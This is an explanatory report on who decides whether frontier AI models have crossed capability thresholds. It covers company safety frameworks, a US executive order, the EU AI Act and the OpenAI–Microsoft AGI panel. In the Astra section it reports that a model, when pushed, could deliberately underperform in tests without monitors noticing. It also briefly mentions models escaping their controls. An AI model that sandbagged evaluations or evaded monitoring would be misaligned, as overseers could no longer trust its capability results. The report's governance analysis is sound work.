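# Independent expert determination of frontier AI capability thresholds

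## What is being decided, and what is expert determination?

Expert determination is a procedure in which the parties to a contract agree that a named or appointed expert will decide a defined question, and that the answer will bind them. Companies use it to value shares, check royalties and settle whether a machine performs as its maker promised. Similar questions now arise for AI models, because contracts, laws and company safety policies attach consequences to a model reaching a stated level of ability, and someone has to decide whether it has. One option is to have independent experts make a binding decision instead of leaving it to the company that built the model.

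The models concerned are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable that exist. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, none of which would qualify today.

### Capability thresholds and their relatives

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers a duty, a right or a restriction when an AI model reaches it. OpenAI has two levels in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to build or release. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while Critical capability could open up unprecedented new ones. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*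 (2026) classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity against "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.) A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

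Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it was still developing, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Later that month, it announced that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI still applied the existing threshold to Astra, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met it, the first OpenAI model to do so.

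The evidence for such findings comes largely from capability evaluations, which are tests or studies meant to show what an AI model can do. Some are sets of problems that a computer can mark in minutes, and others are laboratory studies that run for months. The results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full abilities with prompting, tools or further training.

Regulators and companies can also base thresholds on compute or risk instead of ability. A compute threshold limits or flags models by the amount of calculation used to train them. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties. A risk threshold is based on the combined likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give examples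 from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI equivalent might cap, in percentage points, the increase in the chance that criminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage.

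Developers can measure training compute easily and forecast it early, but it is a very imperfect guide to danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter. Risk is what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably for AI. They therefore recommend that a company first set a limit on risk, then map the steps by which a model could lead to harm, and set its capability threshold at the level of ability where risk would pass that limit. From then on, the company would make decisions mainly by capability. OpenAI addresses compute and capability thresholds in separate documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for Californian and European law, depends on the compute thresholds in those laws, while its Preparedness Framework does not.

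Of compute, risk and capability, capability looks like the most promising question to give to experts, because whether a model can do a specified thing is much closer to what engineers already decide in their work. Compute is mostly a question for an auditor with access to the training records. Assessing risk requires a forecast of what attackers and defenders will do, and setting the risk limit requires a view on how much harm a society should accept. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to decide how much harm is acceptable.

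### The engineer and the turbine

Suppose a power company buys a gas turbine. The maker guarantees 400 megawatts at an air temperature of 15°C, and the price drops for every megawatt short. Gas turbines lose output in warm air, and the acceptance test takes place at 27°C, with a measured output of 368 megawatts. After correcting for the heat, the maker gets 402 megawatts and the buyer gets 396. Both methods are respectable, and a good deal of money depends on the choice. Under the contract, an independent engineer decides. She reads the test records, checks the instruments, works out which correction the contract requires and arrives at 398. The price is reduced for the two missing megawatts, and the plant opens.

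*You do the maths* (2026), a guide to the English law of expert determination by the law firm Haynes Boone, lists deciding whether goods meet performance criteria as a typical use. The procedure starts with a contract clause that describes which questions go to an expert. When a dispute arises, the parties agree on an expert, or an appointing body such as the Institution of Civil Engineers or the International Chamber of Commerce chooses one. The parties usually sign a further agreement with the expert about fees and liability. The expert then works within a remit, which is the question together with the instructions on how to answer it. Unlike a judge, who decides on the evidence and argument the parties present, an expert may investigate and generally has no duty to show the parties the results before deciding. Witnesses and oral hearings are rare, though the parties can provide for them.

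Expert determination is not governed by a statute like those for arbitration. *Manifest Error in Expert Determination*, a note by the law firm Ashurst, describes it as "a creature of contract": the expert's authority comes from the parties' agreement, and the parties can widen it, narrow it or add grounds for challenging the result.

The buyer and the maker could instead have chosen arbitration, which is a private trial before a tribunal. Adjudication, in construction, would have given them a fast decision that binds until a court or arbitrator finally decides the dispute. They could also have left the matter to the project's own engineer, who certifies progress and payment during the work, or asked a panel for its opinion. The table shows the usual position, mainly in English law, though contracts vary a good deal.

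| Procedure | Source of authority | How it runs | Reasons | Finality | Route to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert determination | Contract | The expert investigates within the remit | If the contract requires them | Final unless the contract provides otherwise | Narrow grounds, chiefly fraud or a material departure from instructions |
| Arbitration | Contract, with a statute behind it | Each side presents evidence and argument | Yes, unless the parties agree to do without | Final award, which courts enforce | Limited challenges under the statute |
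| Construction adjudication | Statute, contract or both | A quick exchange, mostly on paper | Commonly, if a party asks | Binding until a final decision | Courts enforce first; a full hearing can follow |
| Project engineer's certificate | Construction contract | The engineer inspects, measures and certifies | Often brief | Usually provisional, sometimes conclusive | A later tribunal can usually reopen it |
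| Advice from a panel | Invitation or terms of reference | As the panel and its client agree | Usually, since the advice has to persuade | None | Usually none, because the panel decides nothing |

The owner of a project normally appoints and pays the engineer who signs the certificate, though the engineer is still supposed to certify fairly. When an AI company's internal safety team rules on the company's own model, its position resembles this engineer's much more than that of the independent engineer in the turbine story.

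### How much "binding" binds

People use the word "binding" loosely, and a drafter can give an expert's determination at least three degrees of force. The weakest is advice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that oversees the Preparedness Framework, recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership may approve or reject the recommendation. Outside experts in an advisory role would have no more power than this group, however eminent they were.

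A decision can also bind until someone revises it. If an adjudicator finds the turbine two megawatts short, the maker has to pay now and may recover the money later if an arbitrator disagrees. Some dispute boards also make decisions that bind in this way. These boards are standing panels of one or three people that follow a construction project and decide disputes as they arise.

At common law, according to Haynes Boone, a final decision binds the parties even if it is wrong, unless the expert materially departed from the instructions or the result came from fraud. Many contracts add an exception for manifest error, a mistake too obvious for any difference of opinion. But the decision is final only on the question the expert answered. If the maker refits the compressor the following month, the finding of 398 megawatts remains final for the old test but can't be relied on to describe the refitted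 machine.

Another limit is that a contract binds only the parties to it, however it is drafted. The engineer's finding settles what the maker owes this buyer, but other buyers of the same turbine remain free to argue their own cases. Similarly, if a developer and its investor agreed that a panel would decide whether a model has passed some threshold, a rival developer or a government could ignore the panel's answer. A regulation binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it, but someone with public authority has to make it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, says governments are starting to require developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Requiring developers to publish a framework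 falls far short of requiring them to accept an outsider's ruling under it.

### Where a model differs from a turbine

Deciding whether an AI model has reached a capability threshold is broadly similar to the turbine case. In both cases, someone sets a level in advance, a consequence depends on whether a test result reaches it, and interpreting the test takes technical skill. The party that knows the most about the machine also has the most to gain from a particular interpretation.

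A megawatt has an agreed definition, but some terms in AI capability thresholds do not. To apply OpenAI's cyber threshold, an expert would have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened". Anthropic had a similar problem with a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to the Preparedness Framework. The threshold concerned AI that doubles the rate of AI progress. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve overall, or doubling the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity might not double the pace of improvement, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) reworded the definition to make clear that it meant overall capabilities.

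Better wording would not remove all disagreement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic's unpublished data when it examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Two capable teams had much of the same evidence, but it did not clearly show whether the threshold had been crossed.

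Tests do not reliably reveal what a model can do. A model that fails a task may later succeed with a better prompt or tool, so a failed test is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. OpenAI says it is developing tests for sandbagging, where a model intentionally underperforms. Successful results can also be hard to interpret. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not provide a strong argument that the risk was high.

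Anthropic looked for better evidence and supported a large laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, partly because, as Anthropic wrote, such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The policy an expert would apply also changes, and Anthropic (2026) lists five versions that took effect between 24 February and 8 July of that year. It can also be unclear what the expert should examine. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic told US securities regulators it had met its AI research threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, while calling that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns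 a model and the other the company's research as a whole. An engineer would not pass a turbine because of next year's design, but an AI expert would need to know from the remit whether to take expected future models into account.

A wrong determination about an AI model can also harm people outside the contract. If the engineer misjudges the turbine's output by two megawatts, one company pays another too much, but both accepted that risk in exchange for a quick answer. If a panel wrongly finds that a model cannot break into well-defended systems, and the developer therefore releases it with weaker safeguards, the losses may fall on a hospital or water company that never agreed to the panel, the question it was given or treating its answer as final.

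## Who decides today whether an AI model has crossed a threshold?

The developer usually decides. The company sets the threshold in its own policy, its staff run or commission the tests, and its executives approve the conclusion. The US government and the European Union have each added an official decision, although neither decides quite the same question as the companies.

| | Company frameworks | US Executive Order 14409 | EU AI Act |
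|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the threshold | The developer | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials | EU legislators; the European Commission can amend it |
| Who measures | The developer's staff, sometimes with outside testers | Federal agencies, using a classified benchmark | The developer counts its computing; the Commission can run evaluations |
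| Who decides | The developer's executives | The federal government | The Commission |
| Who can object | Mainly staff and the board | The order has no procedure for objections | The developer |
| What follows | Safeguards the developer chose in advance | Voluntary early access for the government | Legal duties, backed by fines |

### Inside the companies

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, company specialists assess the dangers of its models and draft a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate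 and on any model development or release plans that depend on it.

The same two people propose changes to the policy, including its thresholds. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to hold the company to its public mission. The officer also decides what the policy's wording means. This is like the turbine maker's chief engineer drafting the guarantee, interpreting it and certifying the test.

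The board and the Trust normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. They have to approve it themselves only if Anthropic accepts that the AI industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and if its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its own models add little to that risk.

Employees can object too. At least 200 of them see the unredacted Risk Report, and employees can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Other outside reviewers may publish their disagreements with a Risk Report, though they have no vote on it.

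Anthropic must commission an outside review of a Risk Report only if the public version omits important information and the report covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded crosses its AI research threshold. The rule therefore doesn't require a review when Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model falls below the threshold, but the Trust has been able to request one since April 2026.

OpenAI has a similar decision process. According to OpenAI, its Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving release, running more tests or strengthening protections, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

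Outsiders find it harder to see who does the measuring. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. Outsiders could not easily check even whether the team still existed.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it runs early-warning tests meant to show when a model is approaching one. Once a model reaches a level, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. General release has to wait until one of the company's own governance bodies finds the safety case adequate.

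Outsiders have recently gained better access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced a pilot with four research organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and assess the alignment of its models (roughly, whether they act as intended), its safeguards and its monitoring. These assessors could find mistakes that OpenAI's staff missed, but finding them would not by itself give the assessors authority to overrule the staff.

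### How OpenAI decided about Astra

OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity illustrates such a chain. OpenAI based its 7 August warning on a few days of internal tests and expert advice, and continued testing.

One of the tests was ExploitBench, a set of problems in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. A model may do well on such problems because it saw the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

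Experts then led tests against a browser and an operating system, both well defended. Astra built an attack that broke out of the browser's protective enclosure and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a particular file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

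This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but the finding doesn't quite match the threshold. The threshold can be met by a model that attacks many hardened critical systems with no human intervention. OpenAI's stated finding was that Astra could attack many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step", given the right tools and access. A person could intervene now and then and the second description would still be true. The announcement also gave only a few examples of systems that Astra had broken into, and did not explain how many would count as "many". (The threshold also has a second, alternative condition, and OpenAI did not specify which of the two Astra had met.)

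If OpenAI interpreted its own threshold loosely, it did so in the cautious direction, which few people would object to. But the same freedom would let a company interpret a threshold loosely to justify weaker safeguards. An independent expert with a written remit would have had to say which condition Astra met and why.

In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough to release Astra, and it did so on 3 September, four weeks after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also hinder agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security flaws. The decision therefore hindered defenders and left some risk with potential victims, and neither group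 had a formal say in it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in a test without the monitors noticing. This casts little doubt on the finding about Astra, because a model can't fake a working attack, but it would be a serious problem for a finding that a future model falls short of a threshold.

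### What has changed since May 2025

Anthropic had acted on similar doubts more than a year earlier. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's policy at the time required these safeguards unless the company could make the case that a model was far enough below the threshold. It could no longer make that case for Opus 4, although it had not found that the model had definitely crossed the threshold.

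Even then, Anthropic controlled both the finding and its consequence. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users bypassing the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger. The argument is plausible, but a company that revises its own standard about a week before having to meet it gives outsiders reason to be uneasy, even if its reasons are good.

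In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. According to GovAI, the original version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current version commits Anthropic to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, though it may still choose to pause at other times. Many of the most demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise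 to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace.

This change matters for any plan to bring in independent experts, because a panel could correctly determine that a model has crossed a threshold and still achieve little if the company has made few promises about what it will do in that case.

### What California and New York leave to the developer

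California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they define their capability thresholds and how they assess whether a model has reached one. They must also describe how they use outside evaluators. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the published framework.

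The attorney general could therefore take action against a company that ignored its own rules. But the developer still chooses the thresholds, and no state official decides whether a model has reached them. When OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows much the same plan. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court might eventually have had to decide whether a particular model was too dangerous to release. Later amendments removed the ban.

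### The NSA and the classified benchmark

The federal government has taken on a narrower question, about cyber capabilities alone. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. The process must include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

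The same agencies had to design a voluntary scheme for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose those partners together, aiming to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before this limited release, not necessarily before public release.

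A designation does not oblige the developer to do anything. The order rules out using section 3 to create a compulsory licence or any requirement for approval before release. A developer that objects to a designation can refuse access and continue as before. It has no formal way to appeal, since the order contains no procedure for objections and creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

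In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside with the relevant expertise can catch errors. The order is less clear about whether the director decides which models meet the standard. It instructs the agencies to "determine the threshold" and then gives "such a determination" to the director, which could mean only the choice of threshold. The later passage on individual models refers just to "the Federal Government". Still, the order names no other official for that decision, and the scheme would probably work as Liu describes in practice.

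Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure buildings and staff who know both AI and cybersecurity, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. She accepts that another layer of assessment would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable.

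Liu's proposal would add an independent adviser but leave the final decision with federal agencies whose staff have security clearance. She compares this with FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud computing services, in which outside assessors test a service and officials decide whether to authorise it. The adviser would be more independent of the developers than of the government, because the Department of Defense, which the order calls the Department of War, would choose the centres and already has contracts with them. The NSA is part of that department. A centre might hesitate to tell an important client that its benchmark was wrong.

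There is a good case for keeping the decision inside government. A useful test of cyberattack skills may reveal which systems American agencies can break into, or how they do it. Publishing the test would also let developers train their models on it, making a high score much less meaningful. The NSA has exceptional experience of attacking and defending computer systems, and its director, unlike a private expert, answers to elected officials. Because the scheme is voluntary, a wrong designation does the developer fairly little harm.

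Secrecy can justify restricting who sees the benchmark, but it doesn't justify letting a single official control both the standard and the result. Experts with security clearance could check the work without making it public. The NSA also has an interest in the result. It collects foreign intelligence, partly by hacking, and designating a model opens the way to early access to a system that is very good at hacking. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a model, which should help, but the agency still has a reason to favor designating models. The case for having someone else decide would become much stronger if Congress later made access compulsory or made the designation a condition of release.

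### The European procedure

The EU AI Act attaches legal duties to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model formally belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This capability threshold is unusual because it moves whenever the best models improve.

The Act presumes that a model above its compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can change the threshold as technology advances. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. So the developer usually determines whether a model has crossed it, by adding up its own compute.

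The developer may argue with its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks despite the amount of training. The Commission decides whether the argument is good enough, and if it isn't, the model stays in the class.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, based on criteria that include the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results, how autonomously it can act and how many people and businesses use it. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel.

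The Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts in June 2026, and they serve in a personal capacity. They can adopt a qualified alert by simple majority if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at European level or belongs in the regulated class. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model, and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

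All these steps are optional for the Commission. It describes the panel as an advisory body and has no duty to designate a model on the panel's advice. An alert is still more than an ordinary opinion. The experts can send one without being asked, and if the Commission did nothing after a well-reasoned warning from a majority of them and the model later caused harm, it would be expected to explain why.

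A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask the Commission to reassess it, but only after six months and only with new, detailed and objective reasons. It can also challenge the designation in the EU courts. Six months is a long time compared with the four weeks Astra took to go from a first warning to public release, though the wait may be reasonable for a company that wants to reduce its paperwork.

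In its news about the panel up to 25 November 2026, the Commission reported neither a qualified alert nor a designation. The regulated class may still contain models, since those above the compute line enter it without either. The panel is also new. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, its members first met in person on 23 November and were still working out the scope of their first projects. They had already given the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, questions for its formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had escaped their controls.

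Developers of models in the class have to evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

But membership of the class establishes only that a model is powerful enough to need supervision. The EU handles narrower questions, like the one OpenAI faced with Astra or whether a model can break into a hardened operating system unaided, through a code of practice. Under the code, developers define their own levels of risk, usually in terms of capabilities, and assess which level a model has reached. The Commission supervises this work and can challenge it, but the developer again makes the first determination.

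### Who is independent, and who decides?

Anthropic writes in its policy that the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably to have third parties determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. It suggests that independent bodies could do some of this work through voluntary arrangements until governments set up such a system. Anthropic's own policy gives outside reviewers access and the right to publish, but leaves the decision with two of the company's executives.

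Of the three arrangements, only the EU's gives the decision to a body that is independent of the developer and did not write the original threshold. That body is the Commission, a political institution that also enforces the Act, not a group of experts. Under the US order, the government is also independent of the developer, but the NSA's director chooses the standard and probably applies it. Under the company frameworks, nobody independent of the developer decides. Independent experts take part in the European procedure and in some company reviews, but only as advisers.

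## What happened to the expert panel in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract?

For nearly six months, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest outside investor, gave a decision of this kind to independent experts. On 28 October 2025, the companies announced that a panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work at least as well as people. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft depended on the panel's decision. On 27 April 2026, the companies announced new terms under which those payments no longer depended on OpenAI's progress. OpenAI had made no formal declaration in the meantime, so the panel never had anything to verify.

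AGI had been in the contract since 2019. The table compares the four versions on the points a lawyer would check in an expert determination clause. The companies published only summaries of the later terms, and most of what outsiders know about the 2023 terms comes from the press and trial evidence.

| | 2019 | 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the terms | Company announcement, press reports, trial exhibit | Press reports, trial evidence | Company announcement | Company announcement |
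| Trigger | A finding by OpenAI's board | A finding by OpenAI's board | A declaration by OpenAI | None |
| Question | Has OpenAI built AGI? | Could its AI earn investors their maximum profit? | Has OpenAI built AGI? | None |
| Decider | OpenAI's board | OpenAI's board | Independent expert panel | None |
| Standard | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | A profit target | Undisclosed | None |
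| Microsoft's means of objection | A lawsuit, unless the contract provided otherwise | Withholding approval of the method | Undisclosed | None needed |
| Consequence | Microsoft loses access to the technology | Microsoft's exclusive rights end | Revenue payments and research rights end | No effect on payments |
| Date if there is no finding | Unclear | 2030 | 2030 for research, 2032 for models and products, none published for payments | 2030 for payments, 2032 for the licence |

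### When OpenAI's board decided

In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and supplied computing power in exchange for access to its technology. OpenAI announced that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The contract let OpenAI's board cut off Microsoft's access once the board determined that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The aim was to keep a potentially world-changing technology from ending up with a single profit-driven company, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations at the time because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

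The 36-page contract came out in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). An expert would struggle to apply nearly every part of this definition. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* questions whether anyone could measure this before people put the system to work, and notes that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define. The contract let the party that would gain most from meeting the definition decide whether it had been met.

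The companies added a second test, "sufficient AGI", when Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI was capable of generating the maximum profits investors were entitled to, even if it hadn't yet earned them. Microsoft had to approve the method for determining whether the AI had this capability.

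The size of the profit target is uncertain, even though a profit target looks more precise than a comparison with human workers. The Information put it at about $100 billion for OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported $92 billion for Microsoft alone, based on planning documents shown in court. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that a witness for Musk testified at the same trial that OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay all its investors what the 2023 agreement allowed. Microsoft's target was also due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of inflation. Even before inflation, four such increases would take $92 billion to about $191 billion, so a model that met the test one year might fail it the next without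 having changed.

The test measured OpenAI's business more than its model's capability. An accountant could have estimated future profits, as valuers routinely do, but the estimate would have depended on prices, costs and competition as well as on the model. If a rival had released an equally good model for free, OpenAI's projected profits would have fallen even though its model was just as capable.

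Microsoft's right to approve the method gave it some protection against a self-serving calculation. Microsoft could also have blocked any result by rejecting every method, unless the contract limited its freedom to refuse. It is unclear how the two tests fitted together. Musk's lawyer said at the trial that the 2023 terms gave Microsoft access to AGI itself, which may mean that only the profit test could still end Microsoft's exclusive rights.

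By 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft were taking the clause seriously. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure its business, and The Decoder reported that Microsoft was withholding consent while it tried to remove the clause. Futurism, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Altman believed OpenAI was on the verge of being able to declare AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed such talk and suggested that the real test would be 10% annual growth in the world economy. The companies also discussed changing the threshold from AGI to "artificial superintelligence", which would have postponed the dispute without making the threshold any clearer.

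*As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) says Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely based on one high-performing model. The *Wall Street Journal* had also reported that the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. If so, an early declaration could have left Microsoft without OpenAI's best technology and without permission to build a replacement.

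### What the panel was for

The October 2025 deal moved the final decision on whether OpenAI had reached AGI from its board to an expert panel, but it also made that decision less important. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Two terms still depended on the panel. Microsoft's rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period.

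OpenAI paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters. On $10 billion of annual revenue, that is $2 billion a year, or roughly $170 million for each month the panel took to decide. The research rights had a fallback date, but OpenAI published none for the revenue share. On the published terms, the payments could have continued indefinitely if OpenAI never declared AGI or the panel never agreed.

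OpenAI's summary is loosely worded about when three of the contract's terms would end. Microsoft's exclusive rights were to last "until" AGI, limits on its own use of OpenAI's technology applied until someone "declared" AGI, and the revenue share lasted until the panel "verifies" it. These could be three different dates if, for example, OpenAI built the system in January, declared it AGI in March and the panel verified that in September. The full contract may well have resolved this ambiguity.

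The word "verified" also doesn't specify how much the panel was supposed to do. The panel could have examined OpenAI's systems and decided for itself whether they were AGI, or it could have reviewed OpenAI's evidence and decided only whether the declaration was reasonable. The second test would have been much easier for OpenAI to pass.

Under the published terms, the procedure starts only when OpenAI makes a declaration. This suited the dispute because Microsoft feared a premature declaration, and OpenAI stood to save money by making one. Under a safety policy, a developer usually has an incentive not to declare that its model has crossed a threshold, because it would then face more restrictions. A panel that can only check declarations would be of little use in that case.

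The companies disclosed hardly any of the arrangements that make expert determination work. In the October announcement, they did not mention:

- how many experts would sit, who would appoint them, or what would happen if the companies could not agree on the names;
- which conflicts of interest would disqualify someone, and who would pay the panel;
- what definition of AGI it would apply, and whether the 2019 wording or the profit target survived;
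- what tests it would run and whether it could examine unreleased models;
- how long it had, whether it had to be unanimous, and whether it would give reasons;
- whether either company could challenge the answer, or OpenAI could try again after a refusal.

Some of this may be in the contract. The trial exhibit establishes the definition as of 2019, but not the one the companies had in mind in 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft published a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) on 27 February 2026, the day Amazon announced a large investment in OpenAI. They wrote that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same, but they described neither.

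### Why the companies dropped it

Two months later, the companies amended the agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence became non-exclusive, and OpenAI became free to sell all its products through other cloud providers.

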